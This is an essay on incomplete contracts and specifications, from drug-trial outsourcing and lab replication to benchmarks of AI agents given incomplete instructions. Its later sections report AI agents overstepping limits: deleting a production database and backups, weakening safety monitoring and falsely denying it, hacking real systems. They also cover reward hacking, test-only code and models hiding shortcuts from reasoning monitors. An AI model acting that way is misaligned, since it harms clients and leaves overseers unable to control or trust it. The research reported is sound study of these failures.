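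Azoulay analysed 6,826 trials that 53 companies sponsored between 1995 and 1999 to see whether companies took these problems into account. The companies used contractors in 17 per cent of the trials. The share was about 9 per cent for first-stage cancer trials, in which doctors usually give a new drug to people for the first time, and 20 per cent for trials of drugs already on the market.

Azoulay measured how much a company hoped to learn from a trial mainly by the share of the trial's sites that were academic medical centres, on the theory that companies choose academics when they want ideas as well as tidy records. The share averaged 65 per cent in trials that companies ran themselves and 45 per cent in those they outsourced. After allowing for other differences, raising the share from 61 to 100 per cent lowered the chance of outsourcing from 17.3 to 14.0 per cent. The pattern held even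 among trials of the same drug, so it does not simply reflect a difference between scientific and unscientific companies.

The measure is imperfect because a company may also choose well-known professors to impress regulators and the doctors who will prescribe the drug. Azoulay looked separately at trials where this motive was probably strong, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the link was weaker there. The data also show what companies chose, but not whether they learned less from the trials they outsourced. Still, the companies seem to have understood what they were giving up. Former employees called the contractors "data sweatshops", but such contractors may be a reasonable choice for a trial whose questions are already settled.

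### A contractor with projects of its own

Drug companies buy open-ended research from small biotechnology firms, and their main worry is that the money will pay for other work. The contractor's scientists may have other clients, products of their own, or questions that interest them more than the client's drug. In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, Lerner and Malmendier (2008) found that half of the research firms they studied had signed at least four other research agreements in the previous three years. In a sample of 100 agreements, the research firms' patents cited about twice as many scientific articles and similar sources as their clients' patents, which suggests that the research firms had more academic interests.

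If the two sides have already chosen a specific compound, the contract can list the experiments to run on it. Otherwise, it is hard to prove that a given experiment belonged to another project. Lerner and Malmendier argue that the client should then have the right to end the collaboration for any reason and, if it does, to take broad rights to the results.

In an example with invented numbers, a client pays for drug research, and the contractor can either concentrate on the client's drug or divert effort to its own interests. If it concentrates on the drug, the drug is worth $100 million to the client, and side discoveries are worth $10 million to the contractor. If it diverts effort, the drug is worth $40 million and the side discoveries $30 million. A contractor that keeps the side discoveries in either case will divert effort.

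Suppose the contract lets the client terminate and take everything, including the side discoveries. The contractor gets a further $15 million if the client continues, and nothing if it terminates. Without the contractor's help, the drug is worth half as much, and the side discoveries are worth a fifth as much to the client as to the contractor. The table shows the client's gain in millions of dollars, before the cost of the research.

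| | Contractor concentrated on the drug | Contractor diverted effort |
|---|---|---|
| Client continues | 100 − 15 = 85 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| Client terminates | 50 + 2 = 52 | 20 + 6 = 26 |

The client continues the contract if the work is good and terminates it if the contractor diverts effort. The contractor therefore earns $25 million from the payment and its side discoveries if it concentrates on the project, and nothing if it diverts effort.

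The payment for continuing can be neither too small nor too large. If continuing cost the client nothing, the client would continue even after diversion, since $40 million is better than $26 million, and its threat to terminate would not be credible. If continuing cost $50 million, the client would do better to terminate even after good work and keep the results. The arrangement also leaves the client $15 million worse off than a contract that could list the experiments, so clients should use it mainly when they can't write such a list.

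Lerner and Malmendier tested this on 580 agreements signed between 1980 and 2001. In 37 per cent of them, the parties could not specify a leading product. Of these, 15 per cent gave the client both an unconditional right to terminate and broad rights to the results, compared with 9 per cent of the others. After the researchers allowed for other differences, agreements without a specified product had roughly twice the odds of including both rights.

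The result supports the theory, but 85 per cent of the agreements without a specified product did not use the arrangement. A simpler explanation is also possible: early research often fails, and a client wants a way out. Lerner and Malmendier reply that such a client would ask for a right to leave only if particular things went wrong, and would not need the broad rights. Their point about the broad rights is persuasive. Their point about leaving is less so, because a client that cannot describe the research may also be unable to list what could go wrong with it.

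They also expected the link to be clearest among poorer contractors, since a richer one could promise to pay the client if the collaboration ended. The link was statistically significant only among contractors with below-median income, but the difference between the two income groups was not significant.

The threat works only if the client notices the diversion, though the client does not have to prove it in court. The threat also affects only the contractor's motivation, so a laboratory that is eager to run the client's experiment may still not know how.

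### Published methods as instructions

A laboratory that repeats someone else's experiment has to work from a written account, so the attempt shows how much that account leaves out. Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. A participant commenting on The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible Research* (2014) said the project used professional core facilities (shared laboratories that carry out experiments for other researchers) with detailed written procedures for every step.

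Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the 53 papers in their project described none of the 193 experiments in enough detail for them to design a protocol without asking the original authors. They graded how much clarification each experiment needed.

| Clarification needed | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
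| Few | 17 | 9% |
| Some | 77 | 40% |
| Moderate | 60 | 31% |
| Strong | 29 | 15% |
| Extreme | 10 | 5% |

Even the description of an experiment in the "few" group left out catalogue numbers for its materials and the cell density at a key step. The description of one in the "extreme" group left out how many cells to inject into each mouse, how to inject them, and on which days to take measurements.

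Even careful authors would leave gaps, so a score of zero out of 193 doesn't necessarily mean carelessness. If an experiment depends on 100 details and its authors have a 98 per cent chance of recording each one, their chance of recording them all is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13 per cent. Journals also limit the length of papers, and readers mostly want to know what the authors found.

When the project asked for clarification, the original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments, but for 32 per cent they did not help at all or did not reply. Some questioned the value of repeating the work, and one answered a request for details by saying that "a standard procedure was used". Authors who received longer lists of questions were only slightly less helpful, so the amount of clarification needed explains little of the difference. Nobody was paying them to answer,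 and a failed repetition could embarrass them, which may be why some did not help. A client who wants the work done has much better reasons to reply, so a contractor should get more help than the project did.

### Changes after the protocol was agreed

With the answers they had, the project's researchers wrote protocols for 87 experiments, and outside experts reviewed and approved them. Laboratories started 76 of the experiments. They needed to change the protocol in 51 and made all the necessary changes in only 21 of these. The project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

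In one experiment, the laboratory injected mice with cancer cells engineered to glow, and planned to give the mice a drug once the glow reached a set level. The mice became ill but no glow appeared. The researchers had to select brighter cells and run a small trial to find out when to look for the glow. In another experiment, at least 80 per cent of the cells had to take up a certain gene before the main experiment could begin. The laboratory tried new cells, new genetic material and the original authors' suggestions, then gave up because the costs kept rising.

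Errington and colleagues do not know why such steps failed. The laboratory may have made a mistake, the protocol may have left out a detail that nobody recognised as important, or the original result may have been wrong. A contractor in this position can't tell whether to ask a better question or to tell the client that the experiment doesn't work. A fixed price would also give the contractor a reason to stop early and blame the instructions.

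The project did have a good way to decide whether finished work was acceptable. The journal *eLife* approved each protocol before the experiment began and told reviewers to judge the finished study by whether the researchers had followed the protocol, whatever they had found. It accepted 17 of the 18 studies submitted. A client can use the same test for contracted research, so that a laboratory gets paid for a sound negative result.

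Reviewers did not always keep to the agreement. Before one study of Ewing's sarcoma, a cancer, they raised no concerns about using some cells that differed from those in the original work. When the results disagreed with the original ones, they said the cells were a likely reason and asked the researchers to call the result "inconclusive". They may have been right about the cells, but a client who dislikes a result can just as easily find fault with a procedure it has already approved.

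### A year spent on stirring

Even laboratories that want to agree can take a long time to find what their instructions leave out. In 2014, Hines and colleagues described a case in which Mina Bissell's laboratory in Berkeley and Kornelia Polyak's in Boston were both breaking down breast tissue and sorting the cells by type. They used the same tissue and the same protocol, but their results did not match. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, finding the cause took them a year. PBS's *Why Should Scientific Results Be Reproducible?* explains that one laboratory stirred the tissue vigorously and the other rocked it relatively gently. They discovered this only by doing the experiment side by side.

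The project participant who had praised core facilities argued that a third laboratory would have spotted the difference at once by comparing the two protocols. Another reader replied that Bissell and Polyak's groups had already compared their written methods and found no difference. Either group could easily have written down how it stirred the tissue, so the knowledge was implicit rather than tacit. Neither thought to mention it, because breaking up the tissue was one of the simplest steps and they were looking for the fault in the harder ones.

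Questions would have helped here only if someone had known to ask about stirring. In other cases there was nobody to ask. David Crotty, who wrote the Scholarly Kitchen article, knew of at least two laboratories that couldn't reproduce their own results after moving to new universities, and eventually traced the problem to slight differences in the local water. They had used the old water for years without knowing that it mattered, much as the shop had never had to consider floods.

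### A protocol written for other laboratories

It is fair to object that journal papers are written to report findings, and that someone instructing a contractor would write down far more. *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner et al., 2019) offers a good test of this objection. Five US research centres measured how strongly eight drugs slowed the growth of one type of human breast cell. One centre sent the others identical cells, drugs and supplements for the liquid the cells grow in, along with a detailed protocol and instructions for analysing the data. The centres were partners in the same programme, so none had an obvious reason to cut corners.

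In the first round, their estimates of the dose needed to halve the cells' growth rate differed by as much as 200-fold.

Some of the variation came from a reasonable substitution. The protocol called for counting living cells under a microscope, but one centre used a common chemical test that estimates their number from a substance cells use for energy. Some drugs change how much of this substance each cell contains. As a result, when measuring a drug's greatest effect on a scale from −1 to 1, the two methods differed by 0.03 for one drug but by 0.61 for another. A laboratory that had checked the substitute only on the first drug would have accepted it.

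At one of the centres that did count cells, the software that analysed the images included dead cells in the count of living ones. Niepel and colleagues concluded that every centre should have processed its images in the same way. Although they wrote the protocol, they had misjudged which details needed the most care. They had expected genetic differences between batches of the cells to be important, but these mattered less than differences between laboratories.

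The objection is partly right, since a protocol written for other laboratories worked much better once its authors had found these faults. Two years after the first measurements, a new technician with no experience of such experiments got results as consistent as an experienced scientist's. Both times, robots dispensed the drugs and washed the plates, which removed some of the errors people make in repetitive work. (Robots would not have prevented the mistake with the dead cells, which was in the software.) But the technician worked at the centre that had led the search for the faults, and could presumably ask a colleague about anything unclear.

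Results from the different centres also moved closer together, though they still varied about twice as much as results within the leading centre. By then everyone knew about the problem with the chemical test, but one centre used the test again, and this was the largest source of error the researchers could identify in the final data.

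## How AI agents behave when instructions leave things out

The chemical test that the research centre used instead of cell counting looked equivalent but was not. AI agents make similar choices whenever their instructions allow them, and researchers can study those choices more closely than a contractor's. They can give an agent a complete specification, then delete one line and run the job again with an agent that has no memory of the first attempt. This separates the effect of the missing information from other factors that tend to accompany it, which most studies of outsourcing could not do.

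The experiments have a weakness of their own, because somebody has to play the client, and it is usually another AI model.

### A hundred commissions from Upwork

SWE-Clar, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, comes closest to ordinary outsourcing. It consists of 100 tasks based on software jobs from Upwork, each of which cost the client at least $4,000. An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, read the client's first request and the messages that followed, and listed what the software had to do. Two reviewers with industry experience then checked the tasks for consistency. The tasks have 512 requirements in total, about five per task, with acceptance tests for each.

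An agent plays the freelancer. It gets the incomplete request and some files, and it can ask unlimited questions of a second AI model, which plays the client and has all the requirements. The agent chooses when to end the conversation, then builds the software alone. A task counts as delivered only if the software passes every test.

Li and colleagues ran two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, with questions forbidden, with questions allowed, and with all the requirements supplied at the start.

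| | No questions | After questions | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks delivered, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Tasks delivered, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Individual requirements met, GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| Individual requirements met, GLM-5.3 Flash | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

Luna failed 94 of the 100 tasks when it worked from incomplete requirements without asking questions, and 25 when it had all the requirements. Missing information therefore explains about 69 of the 94 failures, and asking questions prevented 43 of those.

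The 6 per cent understates how much Luna got right, because a program fails if it misses any requirement. Even without asking, Luna met over a third of the individual requirements, but a typical task has five. An agent with an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each one would deliver only 59 per cent of such tasks (0.9<sup>5</sup>). A client willing to ask for rework could use many programs that count as failures here.

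Li and colleagues tested all nine models on the version with questions, and the models delivered between 39 and 67 per cent of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra came first, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 63 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60. With only 100 tasks, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the order at the top is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra also helped write the tasks and tests, which may have given it an advantage. Its computing cost about $5.39 per task, a tiny fraction of what the original clients paid, though it failed a third of the tasks.

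### Questions the agents did not ask

The agents could keep asking questions for as long as they liked, but when they stopped, the client had fully revealed only 34 to 54 per cent of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. The agents worked out many of the others from the files and from partial answers.

In a separate run, Li and colleagues asked each agent to explain what the client wanted. An agent's software passed the tests for a requirement 86 to 91 per cent of the time when the agent explained that requirement correctly, and 34 to 68 per cent of the time when the explanation was wrong. Agents also wrongly explained 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully revealed to them.

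The simulated client is better than a real one because it knows every requirement, is always available and never changes its mind. Nothing in these tasks therefore resembles the flood, the undecided limit on late fees, or the phone that rings halfway through a booking. The client's answers are also unusually reliable, because a third AI model checks each one before the agent sees it, whereas nobody checks what a shopkeeper tells a programmer. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 draft answers, and about 300 of those contained errors.

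But the simulated client is less forthcoming than a real one. It is instructed to answer only what the agent asks, and it refuses requests to tell the agent everything at once. A shop owner asked about late fees might well add that the shop is closed on Sundays. The scores could therefore overstate or understate how well agents would do on real commissions.

On average, 69 per cent of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the real conversations behind the tasks. The rest came out later, in some cases perhaps because the client had seen some of the work. The simulated client has these late requirements from the start, so the AI agent can discover them more easily than the freelancer could.

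One result goes against what clients and contractors have learned about staying in touch. When Li and colleagues let the two inexpensive models keep asking questions while they wrote the code, Luna's deliveries fell from 49 to 26 per cent and Flash's from 39 to 13. The researchers suggest that the agents mixed up their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. This is a reason to doubt that more contact always helps, at least with these two models. It is a weak test of iterative development, because the simulated client never tried out the software and so could not learn from using it.

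### Missing goals and missing rules

SWE-Clar leaves out many details at once, so it cannot show which omissions do the most harm. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests them separately. It uses seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as producing a sales report or setting the permissions on a folder. One version is complete, and the other six blur or omit the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do). The client knows all of these things, so the gaps are closer to the shop's closed days than to the other four kinds of gap.

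The researchers tested five models in four harnesses. A harness is the program that passes instructions to a model and carries out the model's actions. The researchers made three attempts at each combination, for a total of 20,160 runs.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Broke no rule | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal blurred | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
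| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context blurred | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints blurred | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

A missing goal usually stops the work. The complete instructions for one task include a request to count the lines in a file. The version without a goal gives the file's name and a list of what the agent must not open, but no request. Nobody could be expected to produce a line count from that, so the sensible response is to ask what the client wants, but agents often didn't ask. The researchers examined 141 runs of one model, GLM-5.3, in one harness. In 112 of them, the agent broke no rule but did not finish the task, and it asked a question in only 55 of those 112.

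Agents did more work and achieved less when the context had gaps. They processed about 181,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run when the context was blurred, compared with 107,000 when the instructions were complete. They probably used some of the extra tokens to search through possible sources and compare them.

Missing constraints had the opposite effect from missing goals. Agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but every run that finished had broken a rule the agent had not seen. The agents asked a question in about one run in twenty.

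Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version. The estimated share of runs that finished without breaking a rule would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when the constraints were missing. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question restores everything the instructions left out. The gain is still small for missing constraints because the agents hardly ever asked about them.

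### Scoring agents against rules they never saw

The instructions in one of the tasks suggest that the zero in the last row of the table may not mean agents are reckless. The agent has to find three times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The complete version forbids it to open protected profiles and validation packets, and describes one tool as giving access to protected credentials that the job does not need. The version without constraints drops the ban, presents the same tool as a way to get "the complete validation packet for this task", and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet fails the task even though it followed the client's suggestion.

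The new wording invites the agent to break the rule, which goes further than leaving it out. The researchers' general method for writing these versions allows such invitations, so other tasks may contain them too. A human contractor given this wording would have a good defence for breaking the rule, and the English judge who held that buyers must communicate their special needs might well have accepted it.

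Scoring agents this way can still be defended. The score measures whether the client got what it needed, and a leaked password does the same damage whoever is to blame. Some of the rules are also ordinary professional knowledge, like keeping a server and its backup apart. But a good contractor who opened a packet and found passwords in it would probably close it and tell the client. The scoring gives no credit for this, because opening the packet is already a violation.

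The figure is therefore a reasonable measure of what a client risks by leaving a rule out, but it doesn't measure an agent's judgement well. The blurred version is a somewhat better test of judgement. In the meeting task, it keeps a ban on clearly secret material but describes the forbidden tools as part of the submission process. Across all tasks with blurred constraints, agents kept to the rules in 46.6 per cent of runs. In some of the other runs, agents must have honestly misread a confusing instruction.

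### Vague orders on live systems

An unwritten rule matters most when a mistake cannot be undone. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied how coding agents handle routine maintenance of software already in use, such as deleting old versions of code, cancelling a faulty release or silencing an alarm. They wrote 69 tasks and worded each in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action and identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a system other people relied on. The agents worked in sealed copies of the systems, and no person approved their actions.

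Agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 27 to 46 per cent of all runs, depending on the combination of model and harness. They took no action in many runs, and when those runs are excluded the share rises to 56 to 68 per cent. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small, so stronger agents may do better.

An unclear target hurt performance most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68 per cent of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than necessary. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", the figure was 9 per cent. An unclear action had a smaller effect, lowering the figure from 51 to 29 per cent. An agent should not guess at an unclear target, because however capable it is, it will be wrong three times in four when four files are equally plausible.

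Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake could spread and could not be undone (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent). They asked questions more often as the target became less clear, but not consistently more often as the job became more dangerous.

Ji and colleagues explain this by whether the gap gives an agent something specific to ask about. If three files fit the description, the agent can list them and ask which one the client means, but danger does not point to any particular missing fact. The explanation also fits the results for missing goals and constraints, since an instruction without a goal is obviously incomplete, while one without a constraint, such as "Charge customers a fee for late returns", looks finished.

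How often an agent asks questions also depends on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 32 per cent of its runs in OpenAI's own harness, but in 11 per cent in another called OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Huang and colleagues found a larger difference for one DeepSeek model, which asked in 47 per cent of its runs with incomplete instructions in a harness called NullClaw and in 3 per cent in one called OpenClaw. Ji and colleagues suspect that agents ask more when the harness gives them a dedicated tool for asking, though they did not test this. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the two GPT models that did best with complete instructions came fourth and fifth out of five when something was missing, so a high score on tasks with complete instructions is a poor guide to how an agent handles incomplete ones.

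Many harnesses can require a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of these requests. Perhaps nearly all of them were sensible, but people who approve almost everything may also stop reading the requests.

### Which questions are worth the client's time

An agent that asked about every detail would make few wrong guesses, but answering it could be as much work for the client as doing the job. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much questions help and how many are needed. They deleted details from tasks that agents could already do, then ran agents on the shortened versions to see which deletions mattered. This gave them 285 incomplete tasks. In some runs, the agent could question a simulated user who knew the missing details.

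On tasks that involved using software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47 per cent of the incomplete tasks without questions and 78 per cent with them. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 42 to 74 per cent, but it asked questions in 97 per cent of its runs, compared with 73 per cent for Opus. These were leading models in late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

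The same model could behave quite differently across types of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 73 per cent of its runs on the tool tasks but in only 11 per cent of its code repairs, where its success rate did not improve. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of its code repairs, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent.

What an agent is told about the client also affects how many questions it asks. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet in some runs that the user was waiting to help, and in others that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. With the waiting user, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. With the busy user, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions therefore raised the score about half as much per question as the other 124, which suggests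 that the model could tell, to some extent, which questions mattered.

Pu and colleagues also noticed that a vague phrase can do more harm than omitting the detail. An agent told to use "the file" often confidently picked one, whereas an agent told nothing about a file might notice the gap and ask. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, however, where nobody answered the agents' questions, omitting a detail lowered success more than blurring it did. Once the researchers allowed for answers, agents did better with a missing goal (36.6 per cent) than with a blurred one (31.6 per cent).

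A question can also produce information that makes no difference. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller without helping to choose a flight. Asking when the traveller has to arrive could settle the matter. They define the value of a question as

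g = Q − V

where Q is the result the agent can expect if it asks, after subtracting the cost of asking, and V is the result it can expect if it carries on without that question.

Suppose an agent programming the shop's late fees has a 60 per cent chance of guessing correctly about Sundays, a wrong guess costs £150 to put right, and answering takes £5 of the owner's time. Asking avoids an expected loss of £60 for £5, so g is £55. If the agent had a 98 per cent chance of guessing correctly, asking would avoid an expected loss of only £3, and g would be −£2. These figures assume that the agent uses the answer properly and knows it is guessing. An agent that has never considered Sundays will not ask about them, even when asking would save an expected £55.

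The client must also be able to answer the agent's questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by removing details from bug reports. One model wrote questions, a simulated user answered them from the full report, and a separate agent then tried to fix the bug. Two of the researchers had earlier worked on Ambig-SWE, which tests whether agents can recover missing details by questioning a report's simulated author.

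| Who wrote the questions | Average number of questions | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained for the purpose | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

GPT-5 and the small model did equally well, differing by three faults out of 250, but the small model needed about two fewer questions per fault. It used more of its questions to ask the user about visible signs of the fault, such as error messages, which were the information most closely associated with a successful repair.

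Users can usually say which version of a program they have or send a copy of an error message, but they can seldom explain the order in which its hidden parts run. During training, Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewarded the small model for asking questions whose answers were in the full report. Without this reward, the agent repaired only 24.4 per cent of the faults, hardly more than with no questions. Even with the reward, only 37 per cent of the small model's questions could be answered from the full report. A real user might know things missing from the report, or might have forgotten some of what it contains.

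### Three cases outside the laboratory

Agents have also overstepped vague or mistaken instructions in real systems. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a test copy of the company's system, but its instructions didn't confine it to that copy, presumably because the person who gave them thought the limit too obvious to mention. The agent deleted the real database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on them.

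In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. If nobody had told the agents to leave the monitoring alone, missing information could explain why they weakened it. It is harder to explain why one of them then falsely denied doing so. A client who caught a human contractor in such a lie would suspect opportunism. OpenAI said the behaviour might just be excessive persistence with a task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

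The third case involved a false statement rather than an omission. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In Jackson's terms, the description of the surroundings was wrong, and actions that would have been harmless in a simulation did real damage. Anthropic put only part of the blame on the false description. It found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

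## Which lessons carry over to AI

A person testing what they believed was a simulated computer system would probably stop if they found real customers' records in it, even if nobody had told them to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why people behave this way and why an AI system might not. They start with the reward function, a formula developers use in training to score what a system does. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, and never finished the course.

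Their argument runs as follows:

- Designers get the reward right for the situations they thought about and wrong for some others. Better engineering reduces these errors but cannot remove them all.
- Contracts between people have the same fault for similar reasons.
- Contracts work anyway because law and custom fill the gaps, and both sides know roughly how.
- A worker can predict what other people would condemn, and has reasons to avoid it, such as keeping a job or not feeling ashamed.
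- A system that has only its reward function can do neither. It needs a way to predict what people would condemn, and it must count that as a cost.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because only the boxes affect its reward. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, although the contract doesn't mention vases either. The same person might knock it over deliberately if the boxes held equipment for badly injured patients, and might hesitate again if the vase was sacred. Because the right action depends on the situation, they want designers to build systems that can work out how the people around them would judge an action, rather than build in a fixed list of norms.

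### How far the argument reaches

The robot is not much like an AI agent in 2026. Today's agents run on models that have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing that people dislike broken vases. The example still supports the conclusion, though it looks dated, because the models did not learn this from a reward for moving boxes.

An AI system can also know a norm but give it too little weight. In the security tests, the Claude models had evidence that the systems were real, and Anthropic judged that the models had discounted it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that fines and dismissal are hard to apply to a machine. They suggest building in something like guilt, a penalty the system applies to itself when it predicts that people would condemn an action. But a developer would have to train this with examples and scores, which would have their own gaps.

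Norms don't supply facts about a particular client, either, such as how the tool-hire shop counts Sundays. The argument works better for actions nearly everyone would condemn, such as opening a file of someone else's passwords.

Finally, a reward function and a client's instructions are written by different people. The shop owner who types "charge customers a fee for late returns" is using an agent that a developer has already trained, with rewards the owner never saw. A wrong fee may come from a gap in the owner's instructions or in the developer's rewards. The owner can fill a gap in the instructions by supplying information. A gap in the rewards is closer to a conflict of interest, because the agent may have learned to pursue something other than what the owner wants, and telling it more about the shop won't change that.

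### What an agent can find out for itself

The carmaker's engineers in India lacked professional experience that their colleagues had assumed they had. AI agents have much less trouble with this kind of knowledge. Even the two inexpensive models in SWE-Clar delivered more than 70 per cent of the tasks when they had all the requirements, so they had mostly been missing knowledge of the client. Across all nine models, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between how well a model could explain the client's requirements and how many tasks it delivered. A generally stronger model would probably do better at both, so the correlation is weaker evidence than their comparison of the same model with and without answers.

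An agent can also read far more than a contractor would, so the shop owner can hand over everything without knowing which part matters. Suppose the owner scans fifteen years of the paper ledger and gives it to the agent. The ledger shows 60 tools that were due on a Saturday and came back on a Monday, and each time the owner charged for one day. The agent could work out that Sundays are free, although nobody wrote that rule down. Few programmers would read the whole ledger for a £3,000 job, and the owner would have no reason to suggest it.

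Researchers have studied a similar problem called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a goal from someone's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention it as one response to goals that designers cannot write down. But behaviour is an imperfect guide to what people want. If the owner forgot forty times to charge one regular customer a late fee, the agent might conclude that this customer is exempt. The ledger also contains nothing about a flood that has never happened or a limit the owner has never set, and it cannot convey what a mistreated drill sounds like. An agent can also overlook what it reads, as the second group of programmers did with Naur's compiler.

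The line "be fair to regular customers" is more useful as an instruction to an agent than it was in a contract. It was weak in a contract because neither side could prove a breach to a court, but an owner doesn't need to win a lawsuit against an agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a term that a court cannot check to a goal that designers do not yet know how to train. When they wrote in 2018, trying to put fairness to a shop's customers in a reward function would have been hopeless. An agent can now take the phrase, propose some rules, and show the owner what each would cost the builder with the puncture, though the owner still has to say which result is fair.

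### Cheaper changes and cheaper rules

The programmer charged £150 for the calendar of closed days. An agent might add it in a few minutes for a few pounds, with no change order to negotiate. When changes are this cheap, the client has less reason to write everything down first. In the earlier example, the owner needed to include only rules that were at least 50% likely to matter.

However, that example assumed that each rule still cost £50 to write. An agent can also draft twenty rules about late fees and let the owner cross out the wrong ones. If this brings the cost down to £5 a rule, and a later change costs £100, a rule is worth including when it has at least a 5 per cent chance of mattering, the same threshold as when a human programmer did everything. AI may therefore make specifications longer or shorter, depending on whether the cost of writing rules or the cost of later changes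 falls more. The cost of making decisions is likely to fall least, since the owner still has to think about whether a late fee should ever exceed the price of the tool.

A program's mistakes can be hard to reverse even when its code is easy to change. Suppose the program sends wrong bills to 300 customers. An agent can correct the code within minutes, but the bills have gone out, and some of those customers may not come back. If that would cost the shop £2,000, it is worth spending £50 on a rule that prevents the mistake when the chance of it happening is above 2.5 per cent. If an agent could delete the shop's only copy of its bookings, at a cost of £50,000, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent. The owner can't count on the agent to take more care in such cases, since Ji and colleagues found that agents were about as ready to act when a mistake could not be undone as when it could.

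A backup, or an account that doesn't let the agent delete anything, might protect the bookings better than a rule would. Either would change the surroundings, in Jackson's sense, so that a gap in the specification does less damage.

Errors that nobody notices remain the harder problem. As programs become cheaper, the owner is likely to order more of them but will have no more time to check the bills.

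### No invoice to inflate

A programmer who kept quiet about Sundays could expect to earn £150 from the change order. An agent doesn't invoice the shop, so it gains nothing from staying silent, and it doesn't require another £1,000 to add online booking. If the shop has the source code, the owner can give the next job to a different agent. Hold-up is still possible between the shop and the company that provides the agent, for example if that company's service stores all the shop's records and they are hard to move.

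Ownership gave human contractors a reason to care about things the contract left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest doing something equivalent for AI by training a system on the wider results of its work as well as on the narrow task. A system that labels photographs on a social network could also learn from whether people stay on the network and whether the labels cause public anger. An offensive label would then count against it even if nobody had forbidden that label. The shop owner could try something similar by telling an agent that the fees should bring tools back on time without driving customers away. This gives the agent a way to judge cases the owner didn't mention, but also more room to make decisions the owner would have made differently.

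### A score in place of a payment

Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that paying for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the scores developers give AI systems in training can have the same effect. An order to fetch coffee involves two tasks: fetching the coffee and not hurting anybody in the break room. Rewarding a self-driving car for a fast journey is easy, but rewarding it for consideration towards other drivers is difficult, so the designer may do better to reward speed less strongly than if both were easy to reward.

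A model that learned by passing tests may write code that does no more than pass a client's acceptance test. For example, if the owner gives an agent ten sample hires with the correct fees, the agent could write a program that only stores and returns those ten answers. The program would pass every test but overcharge the eleventh customer. More information about the shop would not help, because the agent already had what it needed to work out the fee rule.

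Scoring could also teach a model to hide what it does. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning as it works, and the developer lowers its score whenever a shortcut appears in that reasoning. The model might learn to stop taking shortcuts, or it might learn only to stop mentioning them. In the second case, the developer would have accidentally created something like opportunism, even though nobody pays the model.

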